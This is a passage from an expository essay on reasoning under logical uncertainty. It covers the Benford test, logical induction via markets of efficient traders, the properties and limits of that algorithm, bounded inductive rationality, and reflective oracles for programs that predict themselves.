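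The third condition implies that the reasoner becomes confident of any theorems that a program can list quickly, even if the lengths of their shortest proofs grow faster than exponentially. If every φₙ is a theorem, we can let both ψₙ and χₙ be "0 = 1". Exactly one of the three is then true, so Mₙ(φₙ) must approach 1. The condition also implies that Mₙ(φₙ) and Mₙ(ψₙ) approach each other if φₙ and ψₙ are provably equivalent. We can show this by applying the condition to φₙ, "not φₙ" and "0 = 1", then to ψₙ, "not φₙ" and "0 = 1", and subtracting one result from the other.

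A sequence that repeats one sentence forever is also quickly computable, so the conditions apply to each individual sentence and make its probability converge to a value coherent relative to T.

*Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* credits Fallenstein with the main part of the proof that such a reasoner exists. The proof uses the variant of Demski's prior that draws random programs and treats their output as lists of sentences. At stage n, the reasoner runs 2ⁿ random programs for 2ⁿ steps each. It accepts a program's list unless a proof of length up to 2ⁿ, or a slightly more thorough check, shows that the list conflicts with what it has already accepted.

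Suppose a program lists only theorems. As n grows, the random draw becomes almost certain to include this program, and the reasoner has time to discard any earlier program that contradicts it. The reasoner then accepts the whole list, including theorems whose proofs are much too long to find.

The guarantee covers the stage at which the reasoner recognises a pattern, but not how long each stage takes. Calculating Mₙ exactly by brute force would require averaging over every way of filling 2ⁿ strings with 2ⁿ bits each. Even at n = 5, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ ways.

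### Two separate solutions

Inductive coherence does not ensure that probabilities match frequencies. For a remote digit of π, it requires the probabilities of the ten possible values to sum to about 1. A reasoner meets this requirement whether it gives 0.1 to every digit or 0.91 to the digit 7 and 0.01 to each of the others. *Inductive Coherence* acknowledges this and says it is unclear how to combine its framework with the one for the Benford test.

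The Benford algorithm has the opposite weakness, because it estimates each sentence's probability from a reference class without checking it against the probabilities of related sentences. If sentences form an irreducible pattern with probability p, their negations form one with probability 1 − p, so the algorithm's probabilities for a sentence and its negation sum to 1 in the limit. Outside such patterns, they need not sum to 1.

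Work on frequencies meanwhile moved further from logic. In November 2015 Garrabrant found a cleaner algorithm for the Benford test, based on "sleeping experts", a machine learning technique in which competing predictors can skip some predictions. He then wrote *Asymptotic convergence in online learning with unbounded delays* with Soares and Taylor. It treats logical uncertainty as a prediction problem in which the reasoner sees the results of small computations, has to predict the results of large ones, and may wait arbitrarily long to learn each answer. In this setting, even the best possible forecaster's average regret (its loss compared with alternative predictions) may not approach zero. The paper's algorithm still converges to the best available predictions, by scoring forecasters only on sparse, independent subsets of their predictions. The known bounds on how long this takes are very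 weak.

In announcing these results, MIRI presented them as solutions to two halves of the problem, and Soares wrote that the methods for one half did not seem to help with the other. He asked for a single algorithm with both of these properties:

- It notices logical relations between claims before it can decide them. Given "this program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number", it should eventually assign probabilities that sum to at most 1, even if it cannot yet run the program.
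- It notices how often claims of a certain kind are true, and so gives about 10% to each possible value of a remote digit of π.

The preprint on the Benford test had proposed a similar goal, a program that passes the generalized test and whose probabilities for each sentence converge to a coherent P. Many ordinary judgments require the ability to use both frequencies and logic. Suppose a program prints "yes" exactly when a certain remote digit of π is even. The reasoner needs frequencies to give each possible digit a probability of 1/10, and logic to add the probabilities of the five even digits and give "yes" a probability of 1/2. Garrabrant found a way to combine the two abilities in February 2016, when he noticed that a gambler could make unlimited profits from a reasoner that lacked either one.

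## Pricing sentences in a market (logical induction)

A gambler can profit from a reasoner that ignores frequencies by betting on many similar sentences, and from a reasoner that ignores logic by betting on several related sentences at once. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) defines good reasoning as resistance to such gamblers. The reasoner's probability for a sentence φ on day n is a price, Pₙ(φ), at which it will buy or sell shares in φ. A share is worth 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner meets the definition if no gambler with limited computing power can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited loss.

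The classical betting argument makes the same demand without the limit on computing power, and so requires logical omniscience.

### Worlds, traders and exploitation

The reasoner learns theorems from a deductive process, a program that releases a growing list of sentences. Dₙ is the list up to day n. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of PA that has a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner's work as a spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column of prices for each day. Writing the prices down separates what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out. Most people know at once that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count to judge whether a sum of fifteen ones is even.

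A trader may hold shares in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. We value these shares using worlds, where a world is any assignment of "true" and "false" to all sentences that respects "and", "or" and "not". A world is plausible on day n if every sentence in Dₙ is true in it. New theorems rule out worlds, and we assume that in the long run the process rules out exactly the worlds that contradict a consistent theory T, such as PA.

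Suppose a trader buys 4 shares in "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.90, sells 3 shares in its negation at 0.05, and sells 1 share in Goldbach's conjecture at 0.98. The trader pays a net 3.60 − 0.15 − 0.98 = 2.47.

| 1 + 1 = 2 | Goldbach's conjecture | Value of the shares | Trader's worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0.53 |
| true | false | 4 | 1.53 |
| false | true | −3 − 1 = −4 | −6.47 |
| false | false | −3 | −5.47 |

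All four rows are plausible at first. Once the process releases "1 + 1 = 2", only the top two remain plausible, and the trader has gained at least 0.53 whether or not Goldbach's conjecture is true.

A trader exploits the market if its worth, across all days and all the worlds plausible on each day, is bounded below but not above. For example, suppose "1 + 1 = 2" is priced at 0.50 every day and a trader buys one share a day. If the statement is proved on day 10, the trader's lowest plausible worth is −4.50, on day 9. From day 10 onwards, its worth is 0.50 times the number of days, which grows without bound.

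A trader can also exploit prices of sentences that the axioms never settle. Suppose T proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. A trader that buys 10 shares in φ at 0.20 and 10 in ψ at 0.30 pays 5. Once "φ or ψ" has been proved, those shares are worth at least 10 in every world still considered possible. If the trader can repeat the purchase forever, it exploits the market.

A trader is a program that outputs a trading strategy for each day, and it is efficient if it outputs the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n. The strategy is a formula that gives the number of shares to buy or sell at any prices the reasoner might set that day. A computable sequence of prices is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. Polynomial time is a convenient limit, and a stricter one would give a less capable reasoner that needs less computing time.

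### Why strategies must be continuous

The reasoner sets its prices in response to the traders' strategies, and the strategies respond to the prices. If strategies can change abruptly with price, there may be no consistent set of prices. For example, a trader might buy one share in φ if the price is below 0.5 and sell one share otherwise, so that it trades at every price. If φ is true exactly when its own price is below 0.5, the trader also profits at every price.

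Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow only formulas built from past and present prices and rational numbers by addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and a restricted form of division. These formulas are continuous, so a small change in price changes the trade only slightly. A continuous version of the trader above might buy one share at prices up to 0.49, sell one share at prices from 0.51, and move gradually from buying to selling in between, making no trade at 0.5. In effect, trades can depend on prices only to a finite precision.

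With two traders and one sentence, we can find the balancing price by hand. Let p be the price of φ. The first trader buys 0.5(0.7 − p) shares, so it behaves as if φ were worth 0.7. The second sells 0.25(p − 0.4) shares, as if φ were worth 0.4. Their combined demand is

0.5(0.7 − p) − 0.25(p − 0.4) = 0.45 − 0.75p,

which is zero at p = 0.6. At that price the first trader buys 0.05 shares and the second sells 0.05. If φ is true, the first gains 0.02 and the second loses 0.02. If φ is false, the first loses 0.03 and the second gains it. Together they gain nothing in either case. The price is closer to 0.7 than to 0.4 because the first trader responds twice as strongly to a given gap between the price and its own estimate.

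With many sentences, the demand for one can depend on the prices of the others, so we cannot solve for one price at a time. Instead, we can use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous function from a solid cube of any finite dimension to itself leaves at least one point unchanged. Here a point is a list of prices. The function adds to each price the number of shares that the traders together would buy at those prices, then raises any result below 0 to 0 and lowers any result above 1 to 1. In the example, it sends p to 0.45 + 0.25p, which leaves 0.6 unchanged.

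At a fixed point, for each sentence, either the traders' orders cancel, or the price is 1 and the traders are net buyers, or the price is 0 and they are net sellers. Buying a share at 1 or selling one at 0 can never make a profit, so the traders' combined orders gain nothing in any world.

### The algorithm

The algorithm combines all efficient traders into one large trader, the firm, and each day chooses prices that the firm cannot profit from.

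1. List the efficient traders. No program can always tell whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial. On day n the algorithm stops each program after the number of steps that its polynomial allows, and records "no trade" if it has not produced a valid strategy. Every pair then behaves as an efficient trader, and every efficient trader is on the list.
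2. Cap each trader's losses. For each trader and each whole number b from 1 upwards, make a copy with a budget of b. Shrink the copy's orders whenever they could take its worth below −b in a plausible world. Stop its trading for good once the trader's worth has reached −b in such a world.
3. Combine the copies into the firm. The kth trader on the list joins on day k, and its copy with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b). Adding up b × 2^(−k−b) over all k and b gives 2, so the firm can never lose more than 2. Although there are infinitely many budgets, the large ones do not restrict a trader by day n, so the algorithm can treat those copies as one.
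4. Set the prices. Go through lists of rational prices until one turns up at which the firm's orders gain at most 2⁻ⁿ in any world. Such a list exists near the fixed point, because the strategies are continuous. The orders involve finitely many sentences, so there are only finitely many combinations of truth values to check. All other sentences get a price of 0 that day.

The firm's total gain is at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so the firm does not exploit the prices. Suppose the kth trader did exploit them. Its losses would be limited, so some budget b would never restrict it. The firm's worth would then be at least 2^(−k−b) times that trader's worth, minus 2, and would have no upper bound. This contradicts the limit of 1 on the firm's gain, so no efficient trader exploits the prices. Oscar Cunningham points out in the discussion of Yuan's piece that the firm is not itself efficient. The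 argument requires only that the algorithm can compute the firm.

Step 2 uses the list of proved theorems to determine which worlds are plausible and therefore which traders have run out of money; step 4 does not use the list. A trader that keeps selling theorems at low prices loses its budget as the proofs appear and stops influencing the prices.

### Deriving properties from profitable traders

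To prove that a logical inductor has some property, we suppose it lacks the property and describe a trader that would then exploit the inductor. For simplicity, the traders below use sharp thresholds instead of the gradual ones in the full proofs.

The price of every sentence converges. If the price of φ fell below 0.4 and rose above 0.6 infinitely often, a trader could buy a share at each low and sell it at the next high, gaining at least 0.2 each time. The trader must never hold more than one share. One that bought 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000 would also profit each round, but its possible losses would be unlimited, so it would not count as exploiting the market. The argument works for any order in which the deductive process releases theorems. A troll who controls the order therefore cannot keep a probability swinging forever, though it can when a reasoner conditions on each theorem.

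The limits, P∞(φ), are coherent. If T proved φ but the limit were 0.9, a trader could wait for the theorem to appear and then buy a share every day at a profit of about 0.1. If T refuted φ but the limit were above 0, a trader could profit by selling shares instead. Suppose T proves that φ and ψ are incompatible, and the limits are 0.3 for φ, 0.4 for ψ and 0.6 for "φ or ψ". Each day, a trader can sell one share each of φ and ψ and buy one of "φ or ψ", collecting about 0.1, and the shares cancel in every plausible world. Such trades force the limits to satisfy these relations, and Gaifman's theorem then gives a probability distribution over the complete consistent theories that extend T.

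Demski's prior also has a coherent limit. The advantage of a logical inductor lies in its prices before the limit.

#### Believing theorems before their proofs

Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be theorems of T that an efficient program can list. Then Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1, however long the proofs are. If φₙ cost less than 0.9 on day n for infinitely many n, a trader could buy one share on such a day, wait until the deductive process settled φₙ, and then repeat. It would gain at least 0.1 each time and never hold more than one unsettled share, so it would exploit the market. The same argument works for any threshold below 1.

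For example, suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but T cannot prove this in general. For each n, T can prove that the output on input n is 0, 1 or 2 by running the program. This sentence is easy to write down even if the run takes longer than the age of the universe. For all large enough n, the reasoner gives the sentence about input n a price near 1 by day n. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who starts to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's new unproved formulas after checking enough earlier ones.

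Looking at the nth sentence on day n is a convention. The theorem also applies to lists in which an efficient program includes only the even-numbered sentences, or only those in square positions. A further theorem shows that once the prices have come to follow such a pattern, they continue to follow it on later days.

The reasoner also learns logical relations between sentences it cannot yet decide. Suppose an efficient program lists groups of k sentences, and T proves that exactly one sentence in each group is true. Then for large n, the prices of the nth group on day n add up to nearly 1. If the sum were above 1.1 for infinitely many groups, a trader could profit by selling one share of each sentence in those groups, since it would eventually owe only 1 per group. If the sum were below 0.9 for infinitely many groups, it could profit by buying. This property covers the main condition of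 inductive coherence, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that logical inductors also meet the other conditions.

#### Distant digits of π

Let φₙ be "the digit of π at position Ack(n, n) is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function. This function grows so fast that no efficient trader could calculate these digits in time. We require the digits to look random to anyone using an efficient method to select sentences from this list, even a method that uses the market's prices. This means that in any infinite subset selected this way, the fraction of true sentences approaches 1/10. More precisely, the method may give each sentence a weight between 0 and 1, and if the weights have an infinite sum, the weighted fraction of true sentences must approach 1/10.

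Under this assumption Pₙ(φₙ) approaches 1/10. If the price were above 0.15 infinitely often, a trader could sell one share on such a day, wait until the deductive process had settled the digit, and repeat. This is an efficient method of selecting days, so in the long run only a tenth of the shares it sells pay out. The trader gains at least 0.05 per share on average, so its worth tends to infinity and its losses from an unlucky start are finite. If the price were below 0.05 infinitely often, the trader would buy instead.

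The assumption resembles the definition of an irreducible pattern in the generalized Benford test, but it doesn't restrict how fast the fractions converge. Nobody has proved that the digits of π satisfy either condition.

Together with the property about groups of sentences, this also implies that if a program prints "yes" exactly when such a digit is even, the price of "yes" approaches 0.5.

Some sequences have no stable frequency. Garrabrant and colleagues consider sentences in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where the sentences in each block are all true or all false depending on a single remote digit of π. The fourth block contains 90% of the first 1,111 sentences, and the next block, with 10,000, may reverse the balance, so the fraction of true sentences may never settle. A reasoner that prices each sentence at 0.5 is doing as well as it can, even though the fraction of true sentences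 so far is usually far from 0.5. A stronger version of the theorem covers this case with a test for randomness that uses only selections of sentences spaced so widely that earlier answers arrive before many more sentences come up. If the digits pass that test, the prices approach 0.5.

#### Further properties

- Calibration: if infinitely many sentences on an efficient list of decidable sentences have prices near 0.8, the fraction of them that are true approaches about 0.8, provided it settles at all.
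- Open-mindedness: if T neither proves nor refutes φ, then P∞(φ) is strictly between 0 and 1. If it were 0, a trader could spend 0.50 on a share at a price below 1/2, then 0.25 on one at a price below 1/4, and so on. It would risk 1 dollar in total for an unlimited number of shares that might each be worth 1.
- Simplicity: an undecided sentence that a program of k bits can output has a limiting probability of at least a constant times 2⁻ᵏ.
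- Infinite theories: the limit gives a positive probability to all the axioms of a theory being true together, if a computer can list them and they are consistent with T.
- Prediction of sequences: add new sentences b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to stand for unknown bits. P∞ then gives every finite string of bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability it has under Solomonoff's prior, which the paper calls the universal semimeasure. The reverse is false, so P∞ strictly dominates that prior.
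- Conditioning: dividing the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ gives a logical inductor for T with ψ as an extra axiom. The ratio needs a cap at 1, because early prices such as 0.12 for "φ and ψ" and 0.01 for ψ would otherwise give 12.
- Consistency: for any computable function f, the price of "T has no proof of a contradiction with f(n) symbols or fewer" approaches 1 by day n. But if T contains enough arithmetic, the limiting price of "T is consistent" stays below 1.
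- Halting: if an efficient program lists programs that halt, the reasoner learns to expect each of them to halt, often long before it could run them.
- Self-knowledge: the reasoner learns what its own current prices are, and learns to trust its future prices more than its present ones.

Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen requirements for reasoning under logical uncertainty from earlier work. They designed the algorithm to meet two of them, computability and resistance to efficient bookies, and proved that ten others follow. The best argument for the criterion is that these ten did not have to be built in separately. The algorithm fails three requirements. One is Gaifman's condition for general laws, which Sawin and Demski proved no computable reasoner can meet if it is both coherent in the limit and open-minded. The other two concern efficiency and the choice of what to think about.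 Garrabrant and colleagues leave open how well the algorithm meets the last two, which concern reasoning from impossible assumptions and using old evidence to support a new theory.

### The limits of the guarantees

All these results describe what happens eventually. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices on the first million days to 0, the result is still a logical inductor, because a trader can make only a finite profit in finitely many days. So the criterion does not constrain what the reasoner believes about any particular sentence on any particular day.

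A known rate of convergence would help, but no computable rate can cover every theorem. Suppose there were a program that, for any sentence φ and margin ε, gave a day after which the price of φ would stay above 1 − ε if φ were a theorem. We could then decide whether any given φ is a theorem by running two searches side by side:

1. Look for a proof of φ.
2. For smaller and smaller ε, look for a day after the promised one on which the price of φ is 1 − ε or less.

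If φ is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If φ is not a theorem, its limiting price is below 1, so the second search succeeds. Together the searches would decide whether φ is a theorem, which no program can do for every sentence of a theory that contains enough arithmetic. This leaves open whether useful convergence rates exist for narrower classes of sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their convergence bounds as poor and leave the trade-off between convergence speed and running time to others.

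Users also cannot make the algorithm work first on a question they choose, such as whether quicksort will beat mergesort on a particular dataset. It prices whatever sentences the traders on its list trade. Savage had asked for a theory that took into account the time and effort that thinking takes. A practical reasoner needs to concentrate on the claims that matter for its next decision and stop when the right choice is clear.

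### Can it recognise an analogy?

Corfield found this last limitation disappointing. In the discussion of Yuan's piece, he suggested that what gives a mathematician a reasoned degree of belief in a conjecture is one of the most interesting aspects of the field. Corfield, like Pólya, thinks much of that belief comes from analogy. One of Pólya's rules is that if A is analogous to B, and A turns out to be true, B becomes more likely. The mathematician suspects some common ground that would imply both, but cannot state it.

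Corfield's example is Leonhard Euler's sum of 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …. Euler treated (sin x)/x as if it were an ordinary polynomial and wrote it as a product of factors, one for each pair of roots ±π, ±2π, ±3π and so on:

(1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²)…

Multiplying this out gives −(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …)/π² as the coefficient of x². The usual series for (sin x)/x starts with 1 − x²/6, so the sum must be π²/6. Nothing in Euler's time justified treating the function as a polynomial, but Karl Weierstrass's factorization theorem later justified factoring it this way.

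The mathematician Mike Shulman thought that Corfield was confusing being unable to direct the algorithm towards evidence about a chosen claim with being unable to form a reasoned belief about it. If the first were unavoidable, he said, it would suggest that mathematical truth is "nonlocal", with no way to tell in advance which statements bear on each other. Corfield replied that a better language than untyped first-order logic might bring related statements closer together. Shulman then asked whether the algorithm, or any like it, could detect analogies.

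Benson-Tilsen answered that in one sense it can. Suppose an efficient program lists two sequences of hard sentences, each about a different kind of object, and the nth sentences usually have the same truth value. A logical inductor will learn this and price each pair similarly, except where a difference in price predicts the truth better. Shulman found this interesting but doubted that many real analogies take the form of two matched lists. Benson-Tilsen agreed and gave a more general argument. If human mathematicians have some procedure for making correct creative leaps, then presumably some efficient program could use that procedure to trade. The reasoner's prices would then have to become at least as accurate as the mathematicians' judgments.

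The general argument is sound if such a program exists, but it applies only to judgments made repeatedly. Euler made a single leap about a single function. The trader that reasons as he did may be very far down the list, with a tiny weight, and would influence prices only after a long record of successes. The criterion therefore ensures that the reasoner eventually learns from good analogies, but it does not explain what makes an analogy good the first time. Yuan suggested that how people actually use analogy is probably a question for cognitive science, while the paper is about how an ideal mathematician with limited computing power ought to reason. But Corfield's question is partly about that ideal too, since an ideal mathematician would also have to judge a new analogy before it had a record.

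### From prices to decisions

A logical inductor assigns probabilities but does not choose actions. Garrabrant pointed out in 2017 that turning it into an agent by having it take the option with the highest expected value according to the prices fails, for reasons related to the difficulty of saying what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. One remedy is to make the agent occasionally act at random, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) do not think rationality should require that. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, their paper, applies the idea of a market directly to choices.

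Their agent faces a sequence of decision problems. Each time it picks one option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory never refers to the rewards of options that the agent did not pick. In place of traders there are hypotheses, efficient programs that recommend an option and promise a reward for it. The agent is boundedly rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

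- Its estimates are not too high on average, in the long run.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have good reason to reject it. It has to test the hypothesis by following its recommendations on some occasions, and on those occasions the total reward must fall short of the total promised by an amount that grows without limit.

Suppose that in each round t the agent can either take a known sum x, which may vary between rounds, or take a bet that pays 1 if the binary digit of π at position 2ᵗ is 1. One hypothesis always recommends the sum and promises exactly x. It never breaks a promise, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and the agent's estimates must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the digits look random to the agent, testing this hypothesis earns 0.5 on average,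 so the agent's estimates must also be at least 0.49. The same holds for any promise below 0.5. Since the agent may not overestimate, it has to earn the larger of x and 0.5 on average. To do so, it must bet when x is below 0.5 and take the sum when x is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. In each round, the hypotheses bid the rewards they promise, but none can bid more than it owns. The agent follows the highest bidder and adopts its promised reward as an estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Each hypothesis also gets an allowance, for example 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Its allowances add up to infinity over all rounds, so it can always afford another test. Because the sum of 1/i² over all i is π²/6, the allowances in round n total π²/(6n). This total shrinks to zero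 as n grows, which keeps the agent's average overestimate from staying above zero.

The agent can also handle a problem that leads a logically omniscient agent into contradiction. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A on this same problem, and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent that knew it would choose A would see that B was worth 1 and choose B, contradicting what it knew. The auction agent learns that B has paid 0 every time it chose B, and comes to choose A almost always.

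When two such agents play a game against each other, their long-run behaviour can settle close to any pattern that gives each agent more than it could guarantee itself by a fixed choice. They can therefore learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, though the theorem does not ensure that they will. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

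Like logical induction, this theory is asymptotic, so an agent that meets its criterion may not value a bet on a remote binary digit at 0.5 at first. The agent must also use slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, which Oesterheld and colleagues prove is unavoidable except in trivial cases. The theory also does not provide what Savage wanted, and they think no theory could specify the best way to use a given amount of computing, such as ten hours on a particular machine, on an arbitrary problem.

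The change from prices to choices also loses the guarantee that the agent's estimates will respect logical relations between sentences. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could build their kind of agent from a logical inductor with some added randomness, and they ask whether a stronger version of their criterion would imply coherence.

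## Programs that predict themselves

The 2013 construction proves that some probability function agrees with its own symbol, but gives no way to calculate the function's values. A program calculates the prices of a logical inductor, so any theory T that can describe computations, such as PA, can express statements about those prices, and can prove what a price was by working through the program's steps. "On day 100, the price of Goldbach's conjecture is above 0.7" is an ordinary claim about a computation, so it needs no new symbol, and the market sets a price for it too.

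### What a logical inductor learns about its own prices

On a given day the price of such a sentence may be badly wrong, because the reasoner may not have learned how the sentence relates to its own program. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it eventually learns the pattern. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be sentences that an efficient program can list, and let a and b be the ends of an interval. Choose margins δₙ that shrink to 0 and that an efficient program can also list. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to 0, such that on every day n:

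- If Pₙ(φₙ) is inside the interval by more than δₙ, the price of "a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b" is above 1 − εₙ.
- If Pₙ(φₙ) is outside the interval by δₙ or more, the price of that sentence is below εₙ.

Suppose the interval runs from 0.6 to 0.8 and today's margin is 0.01. Late enough in the process, a reasoner whose price for φₙ is 0.7 is almost certain that this price is between 0.6 and 0.8, and a reasoner whose price is 0.5 is almost certain that it is not. The theorem does not cover a price of 0.795, because it is within the margin of 0.8. The outer reflection principle is stronger, since it gives complete certainty however close the value is to the end of the interval. A logical inductor is never guaranteed complete certainty and has a zone of doubt around each end, but the doubt shrinks towards zero and a program can compute every price involved.

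The reasoner can also estimate its own prices. For an unknown quantity X between 0 and 1, Garrabrant and colleagues define the expected value on day n as the average price of the n sentences "X > 0", "X > 1/n", "X > 2/n", up to "X > (n − 1)/n". Suppose X is today's price for some sentence and equals 0.72. With ten sentences, a reasoner that knows its price prices the first eight near 1 and the last two near 0, so its estimate is about 0.8. With a thousand sentences, the estimate is about 0.72. For any efficient list of sentences, the estimate and the actual price approach each other.

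### A sentence about its own low price

For each day n, the diagonal lemma provides a sentence χₙ for which T proves

χₙ ↔ Pₙ(χₙ) < p,

where p is a fixed rational number between 0 and 1. If p is 0.8, χₙ amounts to "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 0.8". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that Pₙ(χₙ) tends to p.

The price has to converge to 0.8 because a trader could otherwise profit again and again. If the price of χₙ were below 0.79 on infinitely many days, χₙ would be true on each of those days, and provable in T by running the pricing program. A trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect a profit of at least 0.21 and repeat. If the price were above 0.81 on infinitely many days, χₙ would be false on those days, and a trader could sell a share for at least 0.81 each time and never have to pay out. Both strategies can be made continuous. For example, the buyer can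 gradually increase its order from nothing to a full share as the price falls from 0.795 to 0.79. Every share it buys costs less than 0.8, so every share pays out. The same argument works for any margin around 0.8.

No contradiction follows, because the price on each day is a definite number and χₙ is either true or false. If the price is 0.7998, χₙ is true, and the reasoner has given a true sentence a probability of 0.7998. A contradiction would arise only if the reasoner had to know on day n which side of 0.8 its price was on. If it were sure that the price was below 0.8, it would also have to be sure of χₙ, and the price would be near 1. The self-knowledge theorem does not require this, because the price is in the zone of doubt. The reasoner becomes almost certain that the price is between 0.79 and 0.81, and learns on some later day which side of 0.8 it was on.

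Traders can profit only temporarily from small differences between the price and 0.8. Their strategies must be continuous, so none can switch abruptly from buying to selling at 0.8, and even a very steep strategy does not help for long. Suppose one trader buys 1,000(0.8 − x) shares at price x, selling when x is above 0.8, and a careless trader always sells 0.1 shares. Their orders balance at 0.7999, so χₙ is true and the steep trader gains about 0.02 from the careless one. If the careless trader always bought 0.1 shares instead, the price would be 0.8001, χₙ would be false, and the steep trader would gain about 0.08. These gains end when the careless trader has used up its budget, because with only the steep trader left, the price is exactly 0.8 and no shares are traded.

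A trader could also ignore the exact price and bet on how often these sentences are true, as with the remote digits of π, but could not make unlimited profits this way either. Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that the fraction of true sentences among χ₁ to χₙ repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 0.8, though they do not claim that it converges. Whenever the fraction is close to 0.8, the price has been slightly below 0.8 on about four out of five days so far, and no efficient trader can exploit the order of those days.

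They compare this to a person whose friend owns a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks the person how likely this claim is: "At 10 o'clock tomorrow, you will assign this claim a probability below 80%." The claim becomes false if the person grows confident enough in it and true if they come to doubt it enough, so the person's probability moves back and forth, ever closer to 80%.

### An oracle for programs that use it

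A logical inductor becomes accurate about its own probabilities only gradually. An agent with unlimited computing power also has trouble predicting an agent like itself, but for a different reason.

In the game of Matching Pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. The matcher wins if the choices are the same, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs that know each other's source code. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, the matcher runs the mismatcher, which runs the matcher, and neither ever finishes. No other method lets both players predict correctly, because the player that was going to lose would foresee this and switch its choice. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program halts, does not help, because it gives no answers about programs that consult the oracle themselves.

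Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, describe an oracle that does cover the programs that use it. These programs can toss coins and consult the oracle. A query consists of a program M and a rational number q, and asks whether the chance that M outputs 1 is above q. For programs that are certain to halt and output 0 or 1, an oracle is reflective if it meets these conditions:

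- If the chance is above q, the oracle always answers yes.
- If the chance is below q, it always answers no.
- If the chance is exactly q, it may give either answer, or choose at random with any probabilities.

Separate calls to the oracle are independent, even when they ask the same question.

Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program's own chance of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability r, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − r.

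1. If 1 − r were above 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer yes. Then r would be 1 and 1 − r would be 0, a contradiction.
2. If 1 − r were below 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer no. Then r would be 0 and 1 − r would be 1, again a contradiction.
3. So 1 − r is exactly 1/2, and the oracle has to answer at random, saying yes half the time.

With 0.3 in place of 1/2, the same argument shows that the program outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and that the oracle answers yes with probability 0.7. The outer reflection principle also gives probability 0.3 to the sentence "Pr of this sentence is below 0.3" and 0.7 to its negation.

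The counterpart of a truth-teller is a program that queries the oracle about whether its own chance of outputting 1 is above 1/2, and outputs 1 exactly when the answer is yes. The oracle can then always answer yes, always answer no, or answer yes with probability 1/2. There are therefore many reflective oracles, which differ in their answers about such programs.

A more general definition covers programs that may run forever. The oracle must answer yes if the chance of output 1 is above q, and no if the chance of output 0 is above 1 − q. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise never halts. The oracle must then answer yes for q below 0.3 and no for q above 0.5, and it may give either answer for q in between.

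### Why a reflective oracle exists

The existence proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, as the 2013 proof did, but it makes a guess about programs instead of sentences.

1. A guess gives every query a number, the chance that the oracle answers yes. It also gives every program M a number v(M), the supposed chance that M outputs 1.
2. To revise the guess for a query about M and q, set the chance of yes to 1 if v(M) is above q and to 0 if it is below q. If v(M) equals q, any chance will do.
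3. To revise v(M), look only at M's first step, and treat the state after that step as a new program. If M halts at once, the revised value is 1 or 0, depending on its output. If M performs an ordinary step, it is the old value of the program that M becomes. If M tosses a coin, it is the average of the old values of the two programs that M may become. If M consults the oracle, it is a similar average, weighted by the guessed chance of yes.
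4. The permitted revisions of any guess form a non-empty, convex set. The closed-graph condition also holds, because if v(M) is above q for some guess, it is above q for all guesses close enough to it. By the infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem, some guess is one of its own permitted revisions.
5. In such a guess, v(M) is correct about M's first step, and therefore about its first two steps, and so on. For every t, v(M) is at least the chance that M outputs 1 within t steps, and at most 1 minus the chance that it outputs 0 within t steps. If M is certain to output 0 or 1, v(M) is exactly its chance of outputting 1, and the rule in step 2 is then the condition for a reflective oracle.

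Both proofs work because neither imposes a condition at the exact boundary. In the 2013 proof, every guess has to be a coherent function that assigns probability 1 to T, whereas here a guess only has to pass a check of one computing step at a time. In the 2013 construction, the value of Pr for a liar sentence differs from the sentence's true probability by an infinitesimal, which requires nonstandard models. With a reflective oracle, all the numbers are ordinary, and the uncertainty at the boundary takes the form of a random answer. Neither proof gives a method for finding the function it describes.

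### Agents that reach a Nash equilibrium

A reflective oracle allows agents to predict one another without running one another. Fallenstein and colleagues consider an agent that has to choose action 0 or action 1, and a program that simulates the world after either action. Let U₀ and U₁ be the expected utilities of the two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's designer writes a program E that simulates both actions and outputs 1 with probability

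(U₁ − U₀ + 1)/2.

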